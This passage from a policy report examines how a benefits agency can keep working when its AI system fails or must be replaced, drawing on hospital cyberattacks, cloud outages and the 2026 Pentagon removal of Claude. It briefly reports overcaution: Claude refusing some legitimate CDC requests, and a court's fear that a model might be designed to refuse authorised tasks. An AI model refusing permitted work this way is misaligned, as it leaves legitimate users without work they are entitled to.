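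Most of these experiments studied people who were learning something or had just practised it for a few minutes. None gave experienced staff AI for five years and then removed it, so the experiments are better evidence about the agency's new recruits than about its veterans. A caseworker who joins after the AI arrives and always sees its answer may never learn to assess a claim, and as the veterans retire, recruits like her become the whole reserve team. Someone who decided claims by hand for ten years has more skill to lose but probably loses it more slowly.

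An agency could reduce the problem by changing how its staff use AI. Liu and colleagues mention a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students did worse at unaided maths after using GPT-4, while a version designed to tutor them did less harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that feedback about their own thinking made people hand less of the work to an AI assistant. Recruits could also decide each claim before seeing the system's answer, like the appeal reviewers discussed earlier.

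### Hospitals on paper

Cyberattacks on hospitals are among the harshest tests of a fallback, because staff lose their systems without warning and have to carry on. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) examines US hospitals hit by ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment. According to its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), the number of patients treated fell by 17 to 24% in the first week, to roughly four fifths of its usual level, and recovered within three weeks.

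Among patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose by 34 to 38%. If 30 in every 1,000 such patients would normally have died, about 41 did. An agency that counted only the cases its fallback handled would miss an effect like this on the quality of care.

Some of the patients missing from attacked hospitals went elsewhere. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a study of attacked hospitals in California, where emergency visits fell by 8% in the first week and 16% in the second, then returned to normal within eight weeks. Visits to nearby hospitals rose by up to 7%. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, found that two emergency departments next to a hospital group under attack had longer waits and more patients who left without being seen. Claimants can't take their claims to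 another benefits agency, so all the claims an agency couldn't handle would stay in its queue.

A fallback ran short of supplies after a cyber attack in London in 2024. On 3 June, criminals hit Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for several hospitals. Synnovis's pathology services fell to about 10% of normal capacity and had recovered to about 30% a week later, according to Digital Health's *Thousands of appointments postponed since Synnovis cyber attack* (2024). They were at 54% a month after the attack, though urgent and emergency services had stayed open throughout, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Thousands of hospital appointments and procedures postponed after cyber attack* (2024).

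The hospitals could no longer match donated blood to each patient. They used type O instead, which suits most people, and the blood service soon had to appeal for more type O donors. NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack* reports that the two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed a total of 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 procedures. About four fifths of the postponed procedures, but only half of the appointments, fell in the first four weeks, which suggests that the trusts got their operating theatres back to normal before their clinics. By the sixteenth week, the attack was delaying only 11 appointments and procedures, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024).

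### Outages at shared suppliers

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. For *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), Tully, Rao and colleagues scanned hospital networks over the internet and detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. At least 239 of the 1,098 disrupted services were directly related to patient care, including systems for viewing medical images and monitoring unborn babies. Of the services whose recovery they could time, 58% were back within six hours and 8% were down for more than two days. The scans show which services were down but not how much care continued without them.

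Most fallbacks can cope with a six-hour outage, but *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that hospitals spend an average of more than 24 days on downtime procedures after a successful cyberattack.

On 26 September 2025, a battery fire at a data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took down 647 government systems, 436 of them public services, including welfare platforms (The Korea Times, 2025). On the thirteenth day, only 167 (25.8%) were working again (Asia Business Daily, *Government Network Restoration Rate at 25.8%... 167 Systems Recovered*, 2025). Agencies had to prepare manual procedures, and the government waived fees for documents that people collected in person (Asia Business Daily, *96 Systems Completely Destroyed, Four Weeks Expected for Relocation and Setup*).

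South Korea had built a backup centre in Gongju but never opened it. Construction finished in May 2023. The 25.1 billion won (about $18 million) budgeted for its equipment in 2024 went unspent, and the 2025 budget was only 1.6 billion won, according to Asia News Network's *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*.

Some improvised replacements worked well. Korea's disease control agency switched reports of the most dangerous infections to a telephone hotline, and within a day local health centres were reporting many others through ordinary online forms. For 21 diseases that the agency later compared, the forms had captured 3,913 cases, against 4,098 in the official system once it was running again. But doctors already diagnosed these diseases themselves, and they could still do so after the fire took away their means of reporting them.

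The largest recent outage at an AI supplier began at Microsoft on 12 November 2026. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, says that it lasted more than 24 hours. Deutscher (2026), in *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide*, reports that it affected organisations in more than 70 countries and delayed some court cases. The outage disrupted email and some features of Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, but organisations that ran the email software on their own machines kept their service.

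Public bodies mostly lost a means of communication. Baltimore's services ran normally, though email was delayed, and the UK Supreme Court could still receive documents through its online portal, according to ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026). Anthropic reported that the outage also affected some services involving its chatbot Claude, so an agency that used Copilot and kept Claude in reserve might have had trouble with both. Haranas also lists several outages of Claude itself in August, and a power failure in October that disrupted Google's cloud services in London for about six hours. KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks* reports that the London failure also hit public-sector websites.

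None of these events took away an AI system that had been making the decisions. Nurses and doctors at the attacked hospitals had treated patients the day before and still knew what to do, even if they had to keep records on paper. An agency whose staff have not decided a case in years would probably do worse than the hospitals if it lost its AI system.

### Ten thousand claims and staff for one thousand

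Suppose the agency keeps 40 caseworkers in reserve. Each claim takes one and a half hours by hand, so together they can decide 1,000 in a 37.5-hour week. At 50,000 each, they cost 2 million a year, the amount set aside for a fallback in the earlier worked example. Deciding all 10,000 claims a week would take 400 caseworkers and cost 20 million a year, twice what the AI saves, so the agency cannot afford to keep full capacity in reserve.

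If caseworkers without the AI decide 1,000 of the 10,000 claims that arrive each week, the backlog grows by 9,000 a week. After four weeks it is 36,000, and if the AI stays unavailable and the agency takes claims in order of arrival, a new claimant would wait another 36 weeks. If the AI returns at that point, and it and the caseworkers together can decide 13,000 claims a week, the backlog takes 12 weeks to clear. If they can decide only 10,000, they keep up with new claims but the backlog stays at 36,000.

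A priority rule can change who waits, but it can't shorten the queue. Suppose 800 of each week's claims are urgent because the claimant has no money for food or rent. Caseworkers have time to decide all of these and 200 others, but first they have to find the urgent ones. If judging the urgency of each claim takes three minutes, sorting all 10,000 uses 500 of the team's 1,500 hours. That leaves time for only 667 decisions, too few to cover the urgent claims. Adding a question about urgency to the claim form before any outage would be quicker.

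To shorten the queue, the agency has to avoid making some decisions for a while. Suppose 6,000 of the weekly claims are renewals of existing awards and 4,000 are new.

| Measures, each added to those above | Claims left waiting each week |
|---|---|
| 40 caseworkers decide 1,000 new claims | 9,000 |
| Extend existing awards for three months (6,000 claims) | 3,000 |
| Pay new claimants provisionally if they pass a quick check of identity and residence (2,000 claims) | 1,000 |
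| Borrow 20 assessors from another agency (500 claims) | 500 |

After four weeks, 2,000 people would be waiting for an answer instead of 36,000. The agency would also still have to make proper decisions on 32,000 extended or provisional awards, some of which would have gone to people who did not qualify. If a tenth of the provisional claimants are ineligible and each has received 300, the cost is 60,000 a week. Demanding this money back from people on low incomes could do real harm, so the agency should decide in advance whether to do so. It may also need legal power to pay claimants before deciding their claims, which is hard to obtain during an outage.

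A flaw can be much easier to handle than an outage. If the system wrongly refuses people with irregular earnings, the agency can keep the system's approvals and send only the suspect refusals to caseworkers. Suppose the system refuses 1,500 claims a week, and 600 of these come from people with irregular earnings. The 40 caseworkers can decide all 600 and use their remaining time to check 400 of the other refusals, with no backlog. This works only if someone has identified which claims the flaw affects. If any refusal might be wrong, the agency has to review all 1,500 but has enough staff for only 1,000.

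Withdrawing the system for good is hardest, since the agency has to rebuild its workforce. Suppose it can recruit and train 40 more caseworkers every four weeks. If it switches the AI off at once, the agency will need 36 weeks to reach full capacity, and by then 180,000 claims will be waiting unless it uses measures like those above. It could instead move a tenth of the claims to caseworkers at a time and avoid the backlog, but the flawed system would keep deciding some claims for most of a year. The agency would do best to give its first new caseworkers the kinds of claim the system gets wrong.

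### What the law requires

From December 2027, Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems such as the agency's to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in "a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. They must also know about the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Under Article 26, an organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

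The Act covers two of the six parts of a fallback, training and authority, for the people who supervise the system. It does not require an agency to have enough of these people to do the system's work. A stop button puts a factory machine in a safe state, but it is less clear what a safe state would be for a benefits system, because halting it also halts payments. Article 15 allows high-risk systems to achieve robustness through backup plans but does not require that method.

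Continuity rules are stricter about testing. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires most financial firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year, including a switch from their main systems to backups. The NIS2 Directive, which also covers central government bodies, requires measures for business continuity and disaster recovery. American hospitals that take Medicare patients normally have to run two emergency exercises a year. But a firm could pass a switchover test by moving the same AI model to another data centre, which would protect it from a fire but not from a flaw in the model. Perez's survey found no rule requiring the ability to work without AI, so drills that test it are generally voluntary.

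The law can require such practice, as it does in aviation. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, and American airline pilots must now practise certain manoeuvres under manual control in a simulator, including instrument departures and arrivals. Regulators imposed this requirement even though automation had made flying safer, so requiring manual practice does not imply that people are better than the machine.

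### Practice when the machine is more accurate

People usually object to regular manual work because it gives some people a worse decision. The colonoscopy evidence partly supports this objection. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* compared about 17,600 colonoscopies. Doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of those done with AI and 27.3% of those done without it. But the extra adenomas were mainly very small, and the rates for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, were almost the same. The 2.2-point difference was also smaller than the drop in the Polish study, where detection without AI fell to 22.4%. So if the Polish result reflects a real loss of skill, lack of practice could harm patients more than lack of AI.

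The balance might be different at the benefits agency. Suppose the AI gets 4% of claims wrong, caseworkers in regular practice get 6% wrong, and caseworkers out of practice get 12% wrong. If people decide 500 claims a week by hand to stay in practice, they make ten more mistakes a week than the AI would have made, or 520 a year. In a four-week outage, the reserve team decides 4,000 claims, and being in practice prevents 240 mistakes. With one such outage a year, practising would therefore cause more mistakes than it prevents.

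The agency can avoid most of this by having caseworkers and the AI decide the same 500 claims. The caseworker goes first, without seeing the system's answer. If the two agree, the agency issues the decision, and if they disagree, a senior colleague decides. Claimants lose little or nothing in accuracy, and caseworkers have a reason to take care because their decisions still count. The work occupies 20 of the 40 reserve staff. A cluster of disagreements over seasonal workers' claims would also reveal the flaw that the caseworker suspected. Finding it matters more than the 240 mistakes, since a flaw can affect claimants for years and an outage usually ends within weeks.

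Double decisions keep staff in practice but don't test whether they can work without the system's records or its link to the payment software. To test that, the agency has to switch the system off, perhaps for one day twice a year. About 2,000 claims would arrive that day, of which caseworkers could decide 200. At the recovery rate assumed above, the remaining 1,800 would take about three working days to clear. The agency should choose a day when no urgent payment depends on the system, and should follow the 200 claims until the money reaches people's accounts, in case the payment software accepts decisions only from the AI.

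## Replacing a supplier or component: contracts, market data and forced exits

An agency that finds a flaw in its AI system may be able to avoid returning to manual work by replacing the faulty part or its supplier. Several laws are now meant to make such replacements easier, but customers rarely change cloud suppliers. The largest recent test came in 2026, when the US government ordered its agencies to stop using the AI models of Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The Pentagon took just over seven months to remove them. Most reported difficulties concerned what staff and contractors had built around the models.

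### Why modular designs are easier to change

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, compared two imaginary watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Tempus assembles each watch as a single unit, which falls apart if he is interrupted before finishing it. Hora makes stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the group he is working on. Simon estimated that if the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. An exact calculation gives about 2,000 times.

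Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. Someone can repair one group in such a system without understanding all the others. In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas proposed that each software module should hide a design decision that is likely to change. If a single module handles how the benefits agency stores claims, engineers can change the storage format without touching the payment software.

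Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark turned these ideas into an economic theory in *Design Rules* (2000). Designers first set a few visible rules that define the modules, how they connect, and how to test that they work together. Each module's designers can then freely change anything inside it that the rules don't cover. The book's main case is IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964. Within a few years, other companies were selling disk drives and other equipment that customers could attach in place of IBM's.

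Baldwin and Clark treat each module as a separate option to upgrade. Suppose a supplier offers the agency new versions of three parts of its system. Each has an even chance of leaving the agency 2 million a year better or worse off, and tests will show which. If the agency has to take all three or none, the offer is worth an average of 1.5 million a year. If it can choose part by part, the offer is worth an average of 3 million, because it can take every good part and reject every bad one.

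### What the agency has to be able to move

The model is only one layer of an AI service. To change suppliers without starting again, the benefits agency would need something from each of these layers:

| Layer | What the agency must be able to keep or move | What happens if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The right to install another model and run both during the changeover | The service stops on the day the old contract ends. |
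| Prompts and fine-tuning | The full text of its instructions, and the examples that trained the model for its work | The new supplier has to guess what the old system was supposed to do. |
| Data | Claim histories in a documented format, including what claimants submitted | Old cases survive only as scores and codes. |
| Evaluation tests | Its own set of past claims with answers that assessors have confirmed | The agency has to trust the new supplier's figures. |
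| Identity and logging | Staff permissions, and records of who approved or changed each decision | The agency can't explain an old decision on appeal. |
| Connected software | Documentation for the links to payments, housing and school meals | Engineers have to rediscover each link, sometimes by breaking it. |
| Staff habits | Notes on the system's known mistakes, and time to retrain | Caseworkers watch for the old model's errors and miss the new one's. |

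Fine-tuning is the hardest of these to move. It adjusts the numbers inside a particular model, and those adjustments are useless in a different one. The agency can reuse the training examples if the contract gives it the right to. Prompts are ordinary text and easy to copy, but staff may have spent months finding wording that suits one model and works badly with another.

The tests deserve the most care because the agency needs them to judge every other change. If people with irregular earnings make up 6% of claimants, a random sample of 500 past claims would include only about 30 from them, so the agency should deliberately add more.

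### One interface, different decisions

Many AI suppliers accept requests in a format that OpenAI introduced, so a programmer can sometimes switch a service to another model by changing a few lines of code. However, the new model may decide cases differently.

Even two versions of one company's model can differ. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem. A public health agency has legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, but safeguards designed for the general public may not account for them.

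For the benefits agency, a difference between the old and new models could be much harder to see than a refusal to answer. Suppose each model gets 4% of the 10,000 weekly claims wrong. If they make their mistakes on different claims, they disagree on 800 claims a week, and 400 people whom the old model would have treated correctly now get a wrong decision, even though the overall error rate is still 4%.

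The same score can also mean something different under a new model. Suppose the agency automatically refuses any claim with a risk score above 70. Under the old model, 4% of the people scoring above 70 were eligible, and under the new one 12% are. If each model refuses 1,500 claims a week, wrongful refusals rise from 60 to 180 a week, and no error message appears because 70 is a valid score in both systems.

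The agency could catch these problems by running both models on the same claims for several weeks. Its 40 reserve caseworkers can decide 1,000 claims a week, enough to examine all 800 disagreements, but comparing the models cannot reveal mistakes they share. The parallel run would also help staff learn how the new model tends to fail. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that each model fails in its own way, which people learn through months of trial and error.

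### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act contains one of the most specific exit duties. Since January 2025, it has required financial firms, but not benefits agencies, to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions. A firm must document its exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. The plans must cover moving the service and its data to another supplier or in-house, and the contract must allow an adequate transition period.

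The EU Data Act covers cloud customers more generally, including public bodies. Since 12 September 2025, it has barred suppliers from demanding more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and the switch should then normally take no more than 30 days. A supplier that can show this is technically unfeasible may take up to seven months. Suppliers can charge no more for switching than it costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they can't charge at all.

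These rules would help the agency less if its system is unusual. The ban on switching charges does not apply to services mostly custom-built for one customer. Exportable data exclude the supplier's trade secrets, so the agency could probably export its claim records but not a proprietary model fine-tuned on them. The duty to help a customer reach "functional equivalence" with a new supplier covers basic infrastructure such as computing power and storage, but not finished software.

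The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-22 of April 2025 directs federal agencies to guard against dependence on a single AI vendor, covering matters such as moving data and models, transferring knowledge and making prices clear. It excludes national security systems, where the government began its hardest exit from an AI supplier less than a year later.

Rules like these let a customer leave but don't set a time to consider leaving. The recommissioning clauses in *The urban right to AI* would set one.

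### How often customers leave

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published the final decision of its cloud computing investigation in July 2025. It found that fewer than 1% of customers changed cloud supplier each year. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of the British market. The CMA concluded that technical differences between clouds and fees for moving data out made switching harder.

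A switching rate below 1% doesn't show how many customers are trapped, because most of those who stay may be content. If 5% of customers have a good reason to leave in a given year and 1% do so, the use rate (the share of customers with a good reason to leave who do) is at most 20%. If only 1% have a good reason, it could be close to 100%, though the CMA's evidence about barriers makes this less likely. The switching rate is also for changes of cloud supplier, and an agency can often change its AI model while staying with the same cloud, since the large cloud companies sell access to models from several developers.

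There is little good data on whether public bodies could leave their suppliers. Tran examined indicators from the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank for the United States, China and France, and found that they largely do not measure whether exit is feasible. The indicators cover resources such as infrastructure and investment, but a country can have plenty of these while its ministries are still unable to change supplier.

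American defence audits suggest that buyers often neglect to plan for replacing suppliers when designing a system. US law requires major weapons programmes to use modular open designs where practicable, so that the military can replace parts without depending on the original manufacturer. In January 2025 GAO, Congress's audit office, reported that 14 of the 20 programmes it reviewed were using such designs to at least some extent. Other programmes cited the extra cost and design time as reasons for not doing so. Most programmes' planning documents did not cover all the key elements of modular design. Gaps at the planning stage matter because interfaces become much more expensive to change once suppliers have started building to them.

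### The order to stop using Claude

By early 2026 the Pentagon depended heavily on one AI model. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems, through a partnership between Anthropic and the software company Palantir. ChatGPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok were available only in unclassified systems. An official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) conceded that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because rival companies were behind in specialised government uses.

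The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude could not yet conduct such warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon's leaders thought a private company should have no veto over military decisions. During the negotiations, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

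On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies already using it, such as the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its organisations 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems.

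Some civilian agencies cut off access within hours. The federal personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and by the end of the following week the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems. Replacements were not always ready. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it was telling employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which an exit plan would have covered in advance. The agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any agency-funded work that used Anthropic's AI.

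### What proved hard to replace

The Pentagon's difficulties match the outer layers of the table above. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, relied on prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build new workflows, and developers were frustrated at the prospect of losing their AI agents.

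Scientific American reports that staff had to remove each integration separately, and that any replacement needed strict security approval before entering a classified system. Even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon can take months. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months* reports that, according to users inside the department, the whole job could take up to a year and a half, mostly because they would have to retrain tools, rebuild integrations and recheck dependent systems.

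Companies outside the Pentagon had similar problems. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model so it could keep working on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the California court that contractors did not know what rules applied to existing products containing work Claude had helped produce. Removing a model leaves behind the code and documents that people made with it. A benefits agency would face the same question if its old AI system had drafted the eligibility rules.

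### How long it took, and how well it went

ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's main AI portal on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the move off Anthropic was complete and that Maven had changed over months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By 5 October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. It missed its end-August target because Claude was part of several systems, according to a BBC report relayed by 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. The article puts the delay at about two months, although the dates suggest just over one.

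Either way, the Pentagon finished much sooner than the 18 months some of its users had predicted. This is encouraging evidence that a large organisation can leave an AI supplier without serious preparation. But the 18-month estimate included rebuilding and rechecking the affected systems, which is a bigger task than removing the model. The Pentagon may have met its goal partly by abandoning some workflows or replacing them with simpler ones.

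The people who described the change as a success also had an interest in saying so. Michael, who had written the memo justifying Anthropic's designation, said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the switch had not disrupted operations. Belfiore (2026) points out in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* that Sankar was speaking as a contractor whose own product had depended on Claude. Popularity and speed matter, but they don't show that the new models make fewer mistakes in intelligence analysis.

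One anonymous official told Vincent that Claude could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. This is weak evidence against the replacements, because the official attributed the difference to restrictions on the Pentagon's portal, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email.

The Pentagon also had advantages that most agencies lack. The president had ordered the change, several rival companies wanted the work, and Claude could keep running while engineers replaced it. Anthropic could not have switched off the copies already in military systems, because it has no access to a model after delivery. An agency that uses a model over the internet could lose it overnight if the supplier went bankrupt or withdrew the service.

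The government's break with Anthropic was less complete than the order implied. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, the company was briefing officials on its new Mythos model. News reports that month said that NASA and the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Mythos.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that most of them were unlawful. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI vendor, and the suspension did not require it to keep using Claude.

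The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached a different result under the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage the military's access to AI during an armed conflict. On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

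The two courts also emphasised different risks. Lin noted that a deployed Claude model does not change and that Anthropic cannot alter it. The appeals court's majority thought the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. A company could do this before delivery, even if it has no access to the model afterwards. The Pentagon and cloud companies already test each new Claude model before approving it. Testing makes such a design less likely to go unnoticed, but can't rule it out in any supplier's model.

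The dispute shows that an exit can remove a safeguard. Anthropic's two restrictions were terms of its contract, and Hegseth had told the company that no other vendor had raised such concerns. Those who think the restrictions usurped the military's authority will welcome their removal, but a benefits agency could lose a useful protection in the same way. If its old supplier's contract required a caseworker to check every refusal, that rule would end with the contract unless the agency wrote it into the new one. Protections that claimants depend on are safer in legislation than in a supplier's contract.

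An easy exit also gives the agency more power over its suppliers. This is usually good for claimants, because a supplier that can lose the contract has a reason to fix mistakes. But the supplier may become more reluctant to speak up when the agency misuses the system. In the California case, 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

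### Costs, old interfaces and shared flaws

Keeping parts replaceable costs money and can reduce performance. If the agency uses only features that every supplier offers, it gives up whatever its current supplier does best. Michael now regards the Pentagon's reliance on one model as a mistake, because another company's model might overtake it at any time. But keeping several models approved for classified use must cost more than keeping one.

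The earlier worked example suggests that most of the benefit of a cheaper exit comes from making the agency more likely to use it. Suppose a modular design costs 2 million a year while the AI runs and keeps the cost of leaving at 10 million instead of 50 million. If the agency always leaves a flawed system after year 2, the design saves an expected 12 million and costs an expected 15.2 million, so it isn't worth buying. But the minister who looks only at next year's budget would keep a flawed system if leaving cost 50 million and drop it if leaving cost 10 million. For an agency with such a minister, the cheaper exit raises the value of adoption from −40 million to 57.8 million, before the cost of the design.

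A second objection is that the interface can become very hard to change. IBM's System/360 used 24-bit memory addresses, which limited programs to 16 megabytes. This was enormous in 1964, but customers wrote so much software around the limit that IBM was still working to remove it in the early 1980s. The agency could make a similar mistake by having every connected system exchange a single figure for "monthly income". Replacing the model would then not help a seasonal worker, because no model would receive her earnings for the whole year. Baldwin and Clark's visible rules therefore need review dates of their own, and the agency should look for flaws in them before it blames the model.

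The last objection is the most serious for an agency trying to correct a flaw. A new supplier might train its model on the agency's past decisions, including thousands of wrongful refusals. If the agency then checks the new model by how often it agrees with the old one, 99% agreement could mean that the new model has the same flaw. The ministry may also give the new supplier the same target of fewer payment errors, which could reproduce the flaw.

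General-purpose models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models both answered wrongly on one set of test questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Approving several models, as the Pentagon has done, therefore protects better against losing a supplier than against a mistake all the models make.

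The chance of a shared flaw largely determines whether replacement is better than manual work. Suppose the agency keeps no manual fallback but can replace a flawed system after year 2, at a cost of 10 million and without delay. Let s be the probability that the replacement has the same flaw, and assume the agency then keeps it. Adoption is worth

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (90 − 400s) = 97 − 120s.

If the two systems never share a flaw, adoption is worth 97, more than the 57.8 from a manual fallback that the agency always uses, because the new system keeps saving money. If s is above about 0.33, the manual fallback is better, and if s is above about 0.81, the agency shouldn't adopt the system at all. A changeover as long as the Pentagon's would reduce the value of replacement by up to another 9.

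The agency can lower s by finding out why the first system failed before choosing a second. It should correct the known wrongful refusals in its training data and change the target it gives the supplier. It should also test the new model on claims from seasonal workers that independent assessors have decided without seeing either system's answer.

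## Why governments have withdrawn automated systems

Governments have usually withdrawn automated systems already in use after journalists, courts or official investigators criticised them. Few of the documented cases involve expiry dates. But some critics relied on evidence that official reviewers had recorded years earlier, so formal safeguards may matter more than the immediate causes of withdrawal suggest.

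### What the collections record

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled or paused. They asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents. Public bodies had already put 31 of the systems into use and had dropped another 12 during development or after a pilot. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that came before any confirmed use, many of them on facial recognition.

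Several factors often contributed to one decision, so these numbers add up to more than 61:

| Factor in the decision | Cases |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
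| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Supplier stopped offering the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

The 19 cases attributed to "legal action" include nine in which city councils banned facial recognition or predictive policing after years of campaigning, so at most ten involved a lawsuit or formal complaint. Governments' own doubts about effectiveness were the most common reason overall, but outside scrutiny was common once a system was running. Of the 31 systems in use, 17 had faced critical media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge.

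No category covers an expiry date, a scheduled review or an individual's appeal, although the cases marked "other" could include one. This is weak evidence against expiry dates, because few of these systems probably had one. If each of the 61 systems had a 2% chance of having an expiry date, there would be a 29% chance that none did.

Planned evaluations have led governments to stop some systems early. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited independent reviewers to examine a predictive policing system during a trial, and their findings contributed to the state's decision not to adopt it. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI* recounts how the city tried to build a welfare-fraud model that would not discriminate, then abandoned it. Both governments gave up their systems before anyone had come to depend on them, as Colorado did with the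 AI Act it repealed.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 algorithms that people had campaigned against, including some used by private companies. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them in at least one place. The researchers chose well-documented cases from a range of fields and stopped adding cases when new ones revealed no new themes, so this 60% share is not an estimate of how often campaigns succeed.

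Most organisations that gave up an algorithm did so voluntarily, though few explained why. Some acted quickly under pressure. Oregon's human services department decided to stop using a child-welfare screening tool two weeks after a critical Associated Press story, although the pilot had been running for four years. Cases decided by courts or government enforcers took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home-care benefits, and their lawyers worked 2,000 hours and spent over $40,000 on experts before securing a settlement.

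A newer study, *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), shows that the apparent reasons for abandoning AI systems depend heavily on where researchers look. It identifies 91 abandoned systems among 2,109 entries in a public database of AI controversies, and ethical concerns contributed to the abandonment of 81 of them. In a separate survey, AI practitioners described 17 systems that their organisations had abandoned or, in their view, should have abandoned. Technical problems featured in 14 of those cases and ethical concerns in only three.

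### Three benefits systems compared

| | Robodebt, Australia | Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Parental benefit checks, Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use | 2015 to November 2019 | 2013 to 2019 | 2013 to about August 2025 |
| Early warning | Late 2014, government lawyers | March 2017, a tax authority lawyer | 2016, an official committee |
| First official finding | 2017, tribunal rulings | August 2017, National Ombudsman | 2018, benefits inspectorate |
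| From finding to withdrawal | About 2.5 years | About 2 years | About 7 years |
| Repair | A$751 million repaid, up to A$587 million in compensation | €30,000 for each wronged family | None ordered |

Delays this long can eliminate the value of a fallback. In the earlier worked example, adopting the system is worth 57.8 million if the agency stops using it as soon as a flaw appears, 26.3 million if it stops two and a half years late, and −30.4 million if it stops seven years late.

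### Robodebt

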